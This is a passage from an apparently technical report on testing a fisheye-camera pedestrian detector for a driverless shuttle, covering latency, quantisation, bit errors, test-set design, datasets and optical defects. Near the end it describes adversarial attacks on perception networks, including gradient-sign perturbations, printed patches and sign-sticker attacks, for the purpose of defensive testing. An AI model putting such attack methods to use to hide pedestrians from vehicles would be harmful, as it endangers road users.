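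The usual alternative is to run the software many times and record the slowest run. Que and colleagues ran a small standard network 100,000 times on several computers. The slowest run took up to 1.5 times the median on the FPGA board, up to 4.4 times on a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, and 23.6 times on one data-centre graphics processor. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the data-centre machines were part of a shared cluster and the FPGA board had no other work. But a factor of 4.4 would turn the shuttle's 50 ms of inference into 220 ms, exceeding the time for inference and the entire reserve combined by 87 ms.

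The longest processing time recorded in a test isn't an upper bound, because the maximum tends to rise as the test gets longer. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames cover 56 minutes of driving.

Probabilistic worst-case estimates try to extrapolate from such measurements to rare events. The engineer splits the recorded times into blocks, takes the slowest run in each, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and reads off a time that should be exceeded by, for example, only one frame in a billion. Even that rate isn't negligible, because a fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would process 54 billion frames a year, and 54 of them would be late.

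The bigger problem is assuming that future delays will follow the same distribution as the measured ones. On the FPGA board, Que and colleagues found that 0.07% of frames missed a 100 ms deadline after a clean start, but 0.67% did when the computer had been busy beforehand. An estimate from the first condition would be badly wrong in the second. The team should make a separate estimate for each condition it can identify, such as hot, cold, freshly started or heavily loaded, and use the worst one.

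Processing time also depends on the network, because some networks skip empty parts of the scene and so do a different amount of work on each frame. Que and colleagues timed one whose slowest frame took 2.75 times the median. The ratio was 1.11 for another network that also saves work but does the same amount on every frame. The number of objects in the scene didn't predict the slow frames, so testing only on crowded streets wouldn't reliably expose them.

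### Shared memory and graphics processors

A graphics processor schedules its calculations while running, and its manufacturer's driver software is often closed to inspection. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) worked around this on a self-driving bus by changing when programs submit their work, so that the most urgent work runs first. With 11 chains of tasks sharing the processor, it missed 61% fewer deadlines than an existing scheduler. That is a large improvement for a vehicle much like the shuttle, but the method gives no upper limit on the delay.

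The team could reserve part of the processor for the detector. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, gave each of two networks half the processing units of a Jetson Orin Nano. The networks still delayed each other, apparently because together they drew nearly 20 W, the board's limit, and its clock dropped to about half speed. On the larger Orin AGX, which had spare power, the separation was almost complete. A drop to half speed would double the shuttle's inference time to 100 ms and use up 50 ms of the reserve. The team therefore needs to run its timing tests with every program active and at the highest temperature in the ODD.

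Reserving processing units doesn't reserve memory, which the detector shares with the image processors, the tracker and everything else on the chip. With four camera streams, the shared memory can become the bottleneck. In *Multi-Task Network Pruning and Embedded Optimization for Real-time Deployment in ADAS* (Dellinger, Mendoza Barrenechea et al., 2021), a network for four fisheye cameras had to fit a memory traffic budget of 1 GB per second. The first version used 1.6 GB per second and ran at 8 frames per second. Removing the less useful filters reduced memory traffic to 1.2 GB per second and raised the speed to 14 frames per second. Rearranging the data to meet the memory budget then reduced the speed to 10 frames per second, because the chip had to process the images in smaller pieces. Measuring the frame rate with the network alone on the chip would not have revealed this trade-off.

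Que and colleagues deliberately saturated the memory of their FPGA board while one of their circuits was running. The circuit's median time rose from 52.5 to 65.1 ms, and its slowest run took 88.7 ms. They also found that giving real-time priority to the program that feeds the network, a common remedy for delays, slowed its slowest runs further. Reserving a processor core for that program worked much better.

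### What embedded fisheye detectors achieve

Published timings for fisheye networks mostly come from parking systems. Maddu, Doherty and colleagues (2019) describe one in *FisheyeMultiNet*, Dellinger and colleagues describe another, and *Surround-view Fisheye BEV-Perception for Valet Parking* (2022) describes a third. The table also includes Turkcan's roadside system.

| Source | Hardware | Input | Reported speed |
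|---|---|---|---|
| Maddu and colleagues | automotive chip, 1 trillion operations/s, under 10 W | four cameras, 1,280 × 384 pixels | 10 or 15 frames/s |
| Dellinger and colleagues | automotive chip, about 1 trillion operations/s, under 10 W | four cameras, 2 megapixels each | 10.5 frames/s |
| *Surround-view Fisheye BEV-Perception for Valet Parking* | Qualcomm 8155 | one image, 640 × 480 pixels | 23 ms |
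| Turkcan | Jetson AGX Orin | one image, 1,280 × 1,280 pixels | 23.7 ms on average |

None of these is a worst case. Maddu and colleagues report 15 frames a second in their abstract and 10 in the main text. Waiting for two more frames would take 133 ms at the higher rate and 200 ms at the lower one, and the shuttle would travel about 0.6 m further in the extra time.

The two figures in milliseconds are well below the shuttle's 50 ms, but each is for one image. Four images would take more than 90 ms unless the chip can process several at once without slowing down. The parking network also works on small images, in which the shuttle's pedestrian at 17.7 m would be about 5 pixels wide.

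Much of the delay can come from code around the network. The parking network originally took 180 ms. Solving the lens equation for each object was one of the slow steps, and replacing it with a lookup table cut the time from 120 to 23 ms in one comparison. Moving the final processing off the main processor saved another 27 ms of that processor's time. Lee, Choi and Park (2026) compared ten networks in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices* and concluded that the number of multiplications is a limited guide to how long a network takes on an embedded device, so the team has to measure the time on the shuttle's own computer.

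A timing check also has to measure processing time, because frame rate can improve while processing time gets worse. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign system on a Jetson Orin Nano that processed 9.8% more frames per second after conversion with TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for speeding up neural networks. However, detection and tracking took 34% longer, 46.7 ms instead of 35.0 ms.

Engineers can make timing tests repeatable by replaying recorded camera streams at their original speed. *An Open Panoramic Aerial Robot* (2026) describes such a test for a drone with four fisheye cameras. A run counted only if images arrived at 19.9 to 20.1 frames a second, at least 95% of them came within 5 ms of their due time, and every image decoded correctly. Without such checks, delays caused by a slow disk can be mistaken for delays in the detector. Timing started only when all four images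 were available, which excluded any delay in the cameras, so the shuttle team would need to test the cameras separately. One way is to switch on a lamp in front of a camera and time how long the signal takes to reach the planner.

### Late, missing and mismatched frames

The shuttle needs a watchdog because nobody can prove a useful upper limit on how long inference takes on a graphics processor. The watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, if a result hasn't arrived by its deadline.

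Que and colleagues tested a watchdog with a stand-in workload, six runs of a small network per frame, because their full pipeline was too slow for the 100 ms deadline. When a frame was late, the watchdog published the previous result, shifted to allow for the vehicle's movement and marked as stale. Across 300,000 frames, an output always appeared within 110.2 ms. The extra 10.2 ms came from running the timer as a program on the busy computer. A separate hardware timer would avoid this delay.

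An output that arrives on time may still not be useful if it repeats an old result, which can't include a person who has just appeared. In a separate test, using results that were half a second old reduced the share of pedestrian volume that the full network detected from 14.8% to 11.6%. Que and colleagues acknowledge that even 14.8% is far too low for braking. They estimate that late frames would reduce this share by only 0.003 percentage points on average, assuming that delays are unrelated to what is happening on the road. For the shuttle, the number of stale results in a row matters more. Two add 67 ms, which fits in the reserve if nothing else has used it, but three add 100 ms, which does not fit.

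Dropped frames have a similar effect, and the confirmation rule can make it worse. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in two frames and the camera drops the third. If the rule requires three consecutive detections, the count restarts and confirmation comes 100 ms late. If it allows three detections in any four frames, the delay is 33 ms. The camera should also number each frame so that the software can detect a gap or a frozen picture.

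Time stamps should record when the camera exposed the image. If the software instead stamps the image on arrival, 50 ms later, the shuttle has already moved 0.42 m, and the tracker places a pedestrian that much too far ahead. This uses up nearly half of the permitted 1 m error before any detector error is counted.

The four cameras need a common clock and preferably a common trigger. If they run freely at 30 frames a second, their images can be up to 33 ms apart, and the shuttle moves 0.28 m in that time. Accurate time stamps let the software correct for the shuttle's movement, but it has to estimate how far a cyclist moved between the two images. Without these corrections, fusion may report one cyclist as two. Waiting for the slowest camera keeps the images together, but a single failed camera would then stop all four, so the wait needs its own time limit.

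### Testing the network that goes into the vehicle

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers and then quantise it, converting the numbers to 16 or 8 bits so that it runs faster. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which must be spaced to cover the range needed. In the network of Que and colleagues, 99.9% of the values entering one layer were below 6, but the largest was 206.6. Covering that outlier left only about five levels for most values. Capping the values at 32 allowed finer spacing and solved most of the problem. Elsewhere in the network, using 8 bits instead of 16 would have reduced the average score from 31.4 to 22.0.

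The deployed network kept 92.8% of the original's average score (the IoU of predicted and real volumes, averaged over classes), but the results varied widely between classes.

| Score, percent | Original, 32-bit | Deployed, mostly 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all classes | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Pedestrian | 16.8 | 12.9 |
| Motorcycle | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.5 | 5.5 |

The bicycle score fell by more than half. The deployed network labelled 49% of the volume that bicycles occupied as free space, which a planner may drive into. Bicycles had scored 7.4 in a simulation of the 8-bit network with slightly different settings, so testing in simulation wouldn't have been enough either.

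Compression doesn't always do this much damage. Dellinger and colleagues removed 71% of their network's parameters, and its mAP fell by 2.3 points. Converting the network to a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit precision lowered it by another 0.4 points. These results don't include separate figures for people. The conversion also lowered the score for detecting dirt on the lens by 2.6 points, which matters if the shuttle relies on that function to detect when a camera is unusable.

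A compressed network can lose little accuracy on average and still exceed a limit of one missed encounter in 10,000. If the original network just meets the limit and compression adds one miss per 1,000 encounters, the shuttle misses 11 times as many people as the limit allows, while mAP might hardly change. The team should run both versions on the same recordings and examine every person whom only the original found. It should also recheck the confidence threshold, because quantisation can shift the scores. The final safety tests must use the exact file that goes into the vehicle, on the same type of chip and with the same software versions.

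### Bit errors in the hardware

Radiation, electrical noise or an ageing memory cell can flip a bit in a stored number. The network may then give a wrong answer on time, which a watchdog can't detect. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit format with steps of 1/128, the worst flip changes 0.5 to −0.5. Quantisation therefore limits the size of an error, although a reversed sign in an important weight can still do harm.

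Engineers study this by fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose, run test images and compare the results with those of the undamaged network. Many flips have no important effect, and some cause a crash or an absurd value that software can catch. The dangerous ones produce a believable list of objects with a pedestrian missing. Testing every bit is rarely practical. The pruned network of Dellinger and colleagues has 741,956 parameters, or nearly 12 million bits at 16 bits each. At 10 frames a second, trying each flip on a single frame from the four cameras would take two weeks, and trying each on a thousand such frames would take 38 years. Teams therefore test a sample of flips, and they should count missed people separately from harmless changes in a box or score.

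An activation is an intermediate result for one image, so an error in it normally disappears with the next frame, and the tracker can often compensate for it. A corrupted weight stays until the software reloads it, so waiting for more frames doesn't help. If all four cameras use the same copy of the network, the error can affect all of them.

Error-correcting memory is the usual first defence. It stores extra check bits that can typically repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. Software can also check the weights against a stored checksum. For a network of that size, reading all 1.5 MB every 50 ms would take about 3% of the 1 GB per second that Dellinger and colleagues had available. Limiting activations to the range seen in normal operation stops an error of 10³⁸ from spreading through later layers, but it doesn't stop wrong values that are still plausible. Running the network twice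 and comparing the results catches many brief processor errors, but adds another 50 ms if the runs follow one another. It would not catch a corrupted weight, because both runs would read the same weight and produce the same wrong result.

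## Building the test set

The shuttle has to meet its requirements throughout the ODD, so the test set has to include whatever the shuttle will encounter there, such as rainy evenings and people half hidden by parked cars. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), nobody can list every driving situation, but the test cases should cover all the essential ones. Engineers usually begin by breaking the ODD into factors and giving each a few levels.

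### From the ODD to test conditions

For the shuttle, the factors might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight, low sun, street lighting, unlit night |
| Weather | dry, wet road, falling rain, fog |
| Road user | adult, child, cyclist, person on the ground |
| Distance | under 3 m, 3 to 10 m, 10 to 17.7 m |
| Occlusion | fully visible, legs hidden, more than half hidden |
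| Movement | still, crossing, moving along the road |

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A few are impossible, such as a person crossing the road while lying on the ground, but most could happen. There are too many for a crew to stage with dummies and a fog machine, but a simulator could run them all.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Light and weather alone form 16 pairs, and each test can include only one of them, so the set needs at least 16 tests. It may need a few more to cover the other factors' pairs. Each test covers 15 of the 183 total pairs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in the test set, so a set with 150 of the 183 pairs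 would have 82% pairwise coverage.

*ComOpT* (2021) presents an open-source tool that works this way. Engineers state which combinations are impossible, and the tool suggests the new tests that would increase coverage most. The tool found simulated situations in which Apollo, an open-source driving software, hit pedestrians crossing the road.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, a detector might fail only on children in falling rain with a low sun behind them. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 64 tests, because light, weather and road user alone have 64 combinations, and 16 tests can include at most a quarter of those. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software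 failures, and recommends adding random tests to catch the rest. That figure comes from ordinary software, where a fault is often in a particular branch of the program. A detector has no such branches for a person's clothing or posture, and its recall can decline gradually as several mild difficulties add up.

Difficulty also varies within each level. A pedestrian 10 m away covers about three times as many pixels as one 17.7 m away, yet both are in the same distance level. If the tests use 11 m, the level counts as covered even though its hard end is untested. The team should therefore place tests at the difficult end of each range. It can also use its knowledge of the route to decide where covering pairs isn't enough. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a method based on this idea, called k-projection coverage. For the shuttle, it would make sense to test all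 64 combinations of light, weather and road user. One encounter per combination would still only show whether the detector can handle that combination at all, and estimating how often it fails takes many more (see the next section).

An ODD description usually leaves out where a person appears in the image. For a fisheye camera, this needs to be a factor, with levels such as up to 30 degrees off axis, 30 to 60 degrees, and beyond 60. Overlap between cameras should be another factor, with levels for a person seen by one camera, seen by two, or moving from one camera's view into the next. During that move, the tracker may lose the person or fusion may report one person as two. Adding both factors raises the number of combinations to 15,552, while the lower limit for pairwise coverage stays at 16 test cases.

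*Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (Liu and Shen, 2026) measured how detection accuracy varies with direction on a car with two fisheye cameras facing sideways and two ordinary cameras facing forward. The best detector in this comparison had a mAP of 29.8% to the sides but 22.7% to the rear, which appears only near the edges of the fisheye images.

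For someone 20 m away, the image zone they appear in largely determines whether a second camera also sees them, because a person 45 degrees off the front camera's axis is also about 45 degrees off a side camera's. This no longer holds close to the vehicle. A child crouching below the front camera is at the bottom edge of one image and probably out of sight of the other three cameras. Random recordings will contain hardly any such cases, so the team has to stage them.

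### The available fisheye data

*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) was the first extensive public dataset of fisheye driving images. It has labels for nine tasks, including detecting dirt on the lens. *SynWoodScape* (Sekkat, Dupuis and colleagues, 2022) reproduces WoodScape's camera positions and calibration in CARLA, an open driving simulator. *WoodScape Motion Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another synthetic set, PD-WoodScape. Fisheye3DOD, from *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection*, is the largest of the simulated sets. Liu and Shen converted KITTI-360, which contains real recordings, into a benchmark for 3D detection.

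| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels for detection | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | real, Europe and USA | 46,000 images, about 10,000 public | 2D boxes, object outlines | clear weather, no public 3D boxes, never all four cameras at once |
| SynWoodScape | simulated | 80,000 images announced, about 500 samples public | 2D and 3D boxes, distance for every pixel | small public part |
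| PD-WoodScape | simulated | 16,960 images from four cameras | 2D and 3D boxes, distance | of the weather, only cloud cover varies |
| Fisheye3DOD | simulated | 288,000 fisheye and 432,000 ordinary images | 607,000 3D boxes in six classes | coarse images, eight scenes |
| KITTI-360, converted | real, Europe | 64,080 samples | 3D boxes | no front or rear fisheye camera, very few buses |

*OccTrack360* (2026) cites Dur360BEV, a real-world dataset from 2025. However, Dur360BEV uses a single 360-degree camera, so it has no overlap between neighbouring views.

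None of these datasets could serve as the shuttle's acceptance test. WoodScape's cameras are the closest match to the shuttle's, with the same 190-degree view and 1,280-pixel width, but the dataset has no rain. It also consists of separate frames chosen for variety, so it can't be used to test whether a tracker would find a person within a two-second encounter. Fisheye3DOD has 50-second sequences with night scenes and rain, but it spreads 800 pixels over 220 degrees, or only 3.6 pixels per degree. The pedestrian at 17.7 m would measure about 6 by 20 pixels, compared with about 11 by 37 in the shuttle's image. Public data is useful for training and for rejecting poor detectors early, but the shuttle team still has to record its own test set with its own cameras, on the streets where the shuttle will run.

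### How far results from ordinary cameras carry over

Far more test results exist for pinhole cameras than for fisheye cameras, so suppliers will be tempted to offer the pinhole results as evidence. *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* compared the two camera types in the same simulated scenes. It used BEVDet, which estimates a distance for each part of the image and builds a top-down map, and PETR, which learns the link between image and position without building that map. The scores are mAP from 0 to 1, averaged over matching distances between 0.5 and 4 m.

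| Cameras and method | BEVDet | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Six pinhole cameras | 0.506 | 0.482 |
| Four fisheye, images flattened | 0.304 | 0.274 |
| Four fisheye, images projected on a cylinder | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| Four fisheye, detector adapted to the lens | 0.382 | 0.374 |

Adapting the detector recovered much of the loss, but the fisheye versions still reached only about three quarters of the pinhole scores. Scores fell most for pedestrians and cyclists. For the objects BEVDet detected, the average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.59 m.

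The main cause was resolution, since objects covered only about 15% as much area in the fisheye images as in the pinhole ones. But the pinhole system also had more pixels to begin with, 5.5 million across its six cameras against 2.6 million across the four fisheye ones. The shuttle's cameras have 4.9 million, so its loss could well be smaller.

Distance also affects detection scores. Within 30 m, BEVDet adapted for fisheye cameras scored 0.555, which is 81% of the pinhole version's 0.684. The paper calls fisheye detection within 30 m comparable to pinhole detection within 48 m. The composite scores are close (0.586 and 0.563), but the fisheye system had the easier task because its range was shorter.

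Detectors did worse on real images in Liu and Shen's tests. They ran three detectors trained on pinhole recordings from other cities on KITTI-360 without retraining. Average precision for pedestrians was 0.000 for two of them and 0.009 for the third. The new streets and different camera layout contributed to these low scores, as well as the lens. Training on the mixed pinhole and fisheye images raised the pedestrian scores to between 0.096 and 0.260. Training on flattened versions of the fisheye images gave 0.187 to 0.320.

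The ranking of detectors may not carry over from simulated to real images. BEVDet scored slightly higher than PETR in the simulated comparison, but PETR scored more than twice as high as BEVDet on KITTI-360 (0.266 against 0.121 after training on the mixed images). Liu and Shen gave PETR a larger network and sharper images, so the result may be weak evidence about the two designs, but a buyer comparing products would face the same confusion.

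Failures on pinhole images therefore carry over to fisheye images more reliably than successes do. If a detector misses a person in a sharp pinhole image, it will probably also miss them with a seventh of the pixels, so pinhole tests can rule a detector out. They can also expose errors in the tracker or planner. But a pinhole recall of 99% can't count as evidence that the detector meets any limit in the shuttle's requirements, because nobody knows how many of those people it would still find through the shuttle's lenses.

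### Labelling errors

The team measures recall against labels, but annotators miss some people, who tend to appear small, dark or half hidden in the image. The test records a false detection if the detector finds one of these people and no error if it misses them. Missing labels therefore favour detectors that overlook the same people the annotators missed.

If two annotators label the same recordings independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many people both missed. For example, one might mark 950 pedestrians and the other 940, with 900 on both lists, which makes 990 different people. If their mistakes are unrelated, the true number is about 950 × 940 / 900 = 992, so both missed about two people. That is roughly one in 500, or 20 times the shuttle's limit of one missed encounter in 10,000. The number missed is probably higher, because a person in a dark coat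 at the edge of the image is hard for both annotators to see.

Labelling whole encounters helps, since someone invisible in one frame may be obvious a second later. For staged tests, the crew already knows where each dummy or actor is. Lidar can reveal people whom annotators overlooked, but it also introduces errors. In converting KITTI-360, Liu and Shen assigned labels for static objects to each frame by checking each object's distance and whether it was visible to the lidar. When the lidar and camera are mounted in different places, a label may refer to an object hidden from the camera, or be missing for one in plain view.

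The easiest way to check the labels is to review where they disagree with the detector. Someone should examine every detection counted as false in the test set, because some will be real people the annotators missed. Errors shared by the detector and the labels are harder to find, so a second annotator should also search a random sample of frames from scratch.

### Keeping training and test data apart

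A detector can do well on a test by recognising places it saw in training. Fisheye3DOD uses the first 70% of the frames from each scene for training and the rest for testing, so both parts contain the same streets. If a team divides a single recording this way and keeps two frames a second, the last training image and the first test image are half a second apart, and the same pedestrian may appear in both. This split is acceptable for comparing pinhole with fisheye cameras, because both have the same advantage, but it would overstate how well the shuttle performs on a new street.

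Liu and Shen trained on 258 scenes and tested on 41 from geographically separate areas. Su and colleagues tested on a camera position left out of training, which shows whether the detector can handle a new viewpoint but doesn't by itself ensure that the training and test streets are different. The shuttle will drive a fixed route, so some familiarity with it is acceptable. But people, parked cars and weather change from day to day, so the team should at least split its recordings by date, with no person or staged scene appearing in both the training and test sets.

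The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time the team examines the failures and retrains, the detector becomes better suited to that particular set, even if no test image enters the training data. Choosing a confidence threshold on the set has the same effect. The team therefore needs one set for development and another that it doesn't use until the final test. If the detector fails that test and the team fixes the problems it revealed, the team needs new recordings for the next attempt.

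### Checking that simulated images predict real failures

The team uses simulation for tests that are too dangerous or rare to stage, such as a child falling in front of a moving shuttle. Simulated images have exact labels, but they may be easier or harder than real ones. Sekkat and colleagues trained one network on real images and another on simulated images, then scored how well each network's outlines matched vehicles. The network trained on real images scored 68.4% on real images and 61.2% on simulated ones. The network trained on simulated images scored 69.2% on simulated images and 61.9% on real ones.

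A gap of seven points doesn't look alarming. But an average can't show whether the detector misses the same people in the simulator as on the street. To find out, the team can rebuild real encounters in the simulator, matching each person's position, pose and lighting, and run the same detector on both versions. Suppose it does this for 200 encounters with two simulators:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
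|---|---|---|
| Missed in the real images | 20 | 20 |
| Missed in the simulated images | 20 | 20 |
| Missed in both | 16 | 2 |

Both simulators give the correct miss rate of 10%, but simulator B predicts only two of the 20 real misses, the number expected by chance (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). Its failures happen for other reasons, perhaps because its pedestrians have odd textures. The team could use simulator A to look for dangerous situations, but simulator B would mislead the team. The comparison has to include each important condition, because good agreement in daylight doesn't show that a simulator is accurate for rain at night.

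Optics are a likely source of disagreement. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey, argues that adding fisheye distortion to a simulated image isn't enough, because the blur of a real fisheye lens changes across the image and often has an irregular shape. CARLA has no fisheye camera, so Sekkat and colleagues built theirs by joining five flat images into an open cube and resampling it. This reproduces the fisheye geometry but not the blur or coloured edges that a real lens produces. In an experiment described in the survey, adding camera effects to simulated training images raised a detector's average precision on real images from 58.3% to 62.5%. This suggests that the missing effects matter, although the experiment used ordinary cameras and changed the training images, not the test images.

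Image generators are a cheaper way to simulate test images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) turns combinations of ODD factors into text prompts, generates images from them and looks for combinations on which a classifier does badly. This is a good source of test ideas, but if the generator draws a wheelchair badly, the classifier's mistake isn't evidence that it would fail on a real wheelchair. Someone therefore has to reproduce the failure on real camera images.

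### Dirt, bad light and optical defects

The team should introduce each defect at the point where it arises in the camera. Darkening a finished photograph, for instance, doesn't reproduce night, because a real camera at night also produces more noise and blurs moving people. The table shows suitable ways to produce each condition and scale its severity.

| Condition | How to produce it | Severity scale |
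|---|---|---|
| Dirt | mud on the real lens, or soft-edged masks over recorded images | size of the blocked spot in degrees, and its position |
| Water | spray on the real lens | size and number of drops |
| Glare | low sun or a lamp aimed at the camera, or stray light added before the sensor saturates | stray light relative to scene brightness |
| Low light | night recordings, or raw images with less signal and more noise | light falling on the pedestrian, in lux |
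| Fog | a fog chamber, or haze calculated from distance | visibility in metres |
| Vignetting (dark image edges) | less light towards the edge, then noise, then amplification | share of light left at the edge |
| Chromatic aberration (coloured fringes) | red and blue channels enlarged or shrunk about the lens centre | colour shift at the edge, in pixels |
| Shifted calibration | correct images with the stored camera angle changed | degrees |

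**Dirt and water.** The share of the image that dirt covers is a poor measure of its severity. A spot 40 pixels across covers one thousandth of the shuttle's image, yet it can hide an adult 17.7 m away. A spot covering 3% of the image, on the horizon straight ahead, hides a standing adult until the shuttle is about 3.5 m away, too close to stop from full speed even on a dry road. The shuttle's approach doesn't shift the person out from behind the spot, because someone straight ahead stays in the same direction.

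Water drops act as small lenses that distort and smear the image, so grey blobs pasted onto images are a poor substitute for real spray. WoodScape's dirt labels help train a network to recognise a dirty lens, but they don't show how many pedestrians the dirt hides.

The closest available measurements come from tests with missing cameras. Losing the left fisheye camera roughly halved the mAP of all three detectors that Liu and Shen tested. In Fisheye3DOD's four-camera layout, where the cameras' views overlap more, removing the front and rear cameras reduced adapted BEVDet from 0.382 to 0.315 and adapted PETR from 0.374 to 0.244. A half-obscured image could do more harm than a missing one if the software still treats it as reliable.

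The pass limit for dirt is the largest spot that, in the worst position, still lets the system meet its limit for missed detections. Any larger spot has to trigger the dirt detection that runs while the shuttle drives. For water, the test should use the heaviest rain in the ODD and the drops it leaves on the actual lens cover.

**Glare, low light and fog.** Stray light reduces contrast and can push the sensor past its limit. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 against a background of 100, on a scale that ends at 255. If stray light adds 200 to both, they reach 260 and 300, but the camera records both as 255 and the pedestrian can't be distinguished from the background.

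In low light, the random arrival of light particles causes visible noise. A pixel that collects 400 electrons has a signal about 20 times the noise. With a sixteenth of the light, it collects 25 electrons, and the signal is only five times the noise. The camera may compensate with a longer exposure, but this blurs moving objects. In a 33 ms exposure, a child running across the street 17.7 m away blurs across about two pixels, while an adult at that distance is only 11 pixels wide.

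Fog mixes the light from an object with light scattered by the air:

recorded brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), with t = e^(−3d/V),

where d is the distance and V the visibility. At 17.7 m, a pedestrian keeps 77% of their contrast when visibility is 200 m, 59% at 100 m and 35% at 50 m. The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which simulators supply and real fisheye recordings usually lack.

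Sekkat and colleagues and Fisheye3DOD both varied weather and light, but neither reports scores for each condition, so the shuttle team will have to measure the drop in performance from glare, darkness and fog itself. The pass limits come from the ODD. The team measures the darkest spot on the route, the strongest low sun and the thickest fog in which the shuttle may drive, and the system has to meet its miss limit in each. If it fails in 100 m visibility but passes in 150 m, the operator can stop the service or slow the shuttle when visibility drops below 150 m.

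**Vignetting and chromatic aberration.** Cameras usually brighten the dark edges of a fisheye image electronically. According to the survey of fisheye optics, this improves the appearance but not the signal-to-noise ratio. If the edge receives a quarter of the light, brightening it fourfold still leaves the ratio there at half its value in the centre. A test that only darkens the edges of a finished image therefore misses the main difficulty, which is the lower signal-to-noise ratio at the edges.

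Coloured fringes also grow towards the edge. Enlarging the red channel by 0.2% shifts it by 0.4 pixels at 30 degrees off axis and 1.2 pixels at 90 degrees. For comparison, the survey cites measurements showing that changing the aperture of one fisheye lens altered the red shift by 0.5 pixels.

The measured effects of lens defects are inconsistent. Adding vignetting to ordinary road images raised a car detector's precision from 83.1% to 89.0%, though precision doesn't account for missed cars. In another study, a simulated lens with both coloured fringes and blur reduced average precision for cars from 78% to between 67% and 76%, depending on focus. Some networks judged distance better with such defects, probably because blur and fringes vary with distance and so provide a clue. Nearly all this work used narrow lenses, and the survey found no study that isolated the effect of coloured fringes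 in fisheye images. The literature doesn't provide a safe tolerance, so the team should ask the supplier for the worst lens that would still pass factory inspection, reproduce its defects in the test images and require the system to meet the same miss limit as with a good lens.

**Shifted calibration.** The pass limit for this test follows from the position requirement. At 17.7 m, with the camera 1 m above the road, an upward or downward tilt of 0.18 degrees shifts the estimated position by 1 m, the full allowance. A sideways rotation can reach almost one degree before it exceeds the 0.3 m limit. Turkcan reported a quarter-degree error for a lens calibration, which would be too much in the vertical direction if the software relied only on where the feet meet the ground. The test should start at 0.05 degrees and increase from there. A detector such as PETR also uses the calibration inside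 the network, so the team has to count missed people as well as position errors.

The system should meet these pass limits separately in each condition, as in each sector around the vehicle, because an average can be within the limit even when the miss rate in a rare condition is far above it. Suppose the system misses 0.5 people per 10,000 encounters in good conditions, which make up 95% of encounters, and 10 per 10,000 on rainy nights, which make up the rest. The average is just under one per 10,000 and meets the requirement, yet the system is 20 times as likely to miss a pedestrian on a rainy night as in good conditions.

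As with a compressed network, the team should examine each person the system detects only in the clean version of an encounter, then repeat part of the test with real mud and darkness. The true severity of artificial defects is uncertain because they add to any blur and noise already in the recorded images.

### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a network fail. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the search as an optimisation problem: find the change, within a set limit, that causes the largest error. A simple method uses the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel value affects the error, and moves every value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

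altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient).

Random noise of the same strength is far less harmful because its effects mostly cancel out. A pedestrian of 11 by 37 pixels has 1,221 colour values. If a detector added them up with equal weights, random changes would typically shift the total by about 35ε (the square root of 1,221, times ε), while changes that all push the total in the same direction would shift it by 1,221ε. The same thing happens in real networks, though they are more complicated. A detector can therefore pass thousands of random corruption tests even though a harmful change of the same size exists. For example, vignetting improved precision in the car experiment, but another team deliberately shaped it to fool an image classifier.

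An attacker on the street can print a patch and wear it or stick it on something, but can't adjust every pixel. The patch has to work from different angles and distances. Yan and Yin mark only two of the 50 attack methods in their overview as physical. The best-known road demonstrations involve signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier they attacked misread it in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck tape on a 35 mph sign, and two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph and began to accelerate.

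These results don't measure how easily someone could hide a pedestrian from the shuttle. Low resolution makes the attack harder at a distance, where a patch 40 cm wide covers only about 9 pixels at 17.7 m. At 3 m it covers about 50, so the danger may be greatest when the shuttle is about to pull away. The team should give a specialist full access to the network, print the resulting patches and film them through the shuttle's own cameras at several distances. If every patch fails, the test shows only that the network resisted the attacks tried. A more skilful attacker might still succeed, and only a proof can establish that no change within a stated limit would work.

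## Deciding how much testing is enough

The shuttle's requirements allow one missed encounter in 10,000. A test can't measure a rate that low exactly, but it can put an upper limit on it. That limit depends mostly on the number of separate encounters the team has collected, which is usually far smaller than the number of images.

### What a test without misses shows

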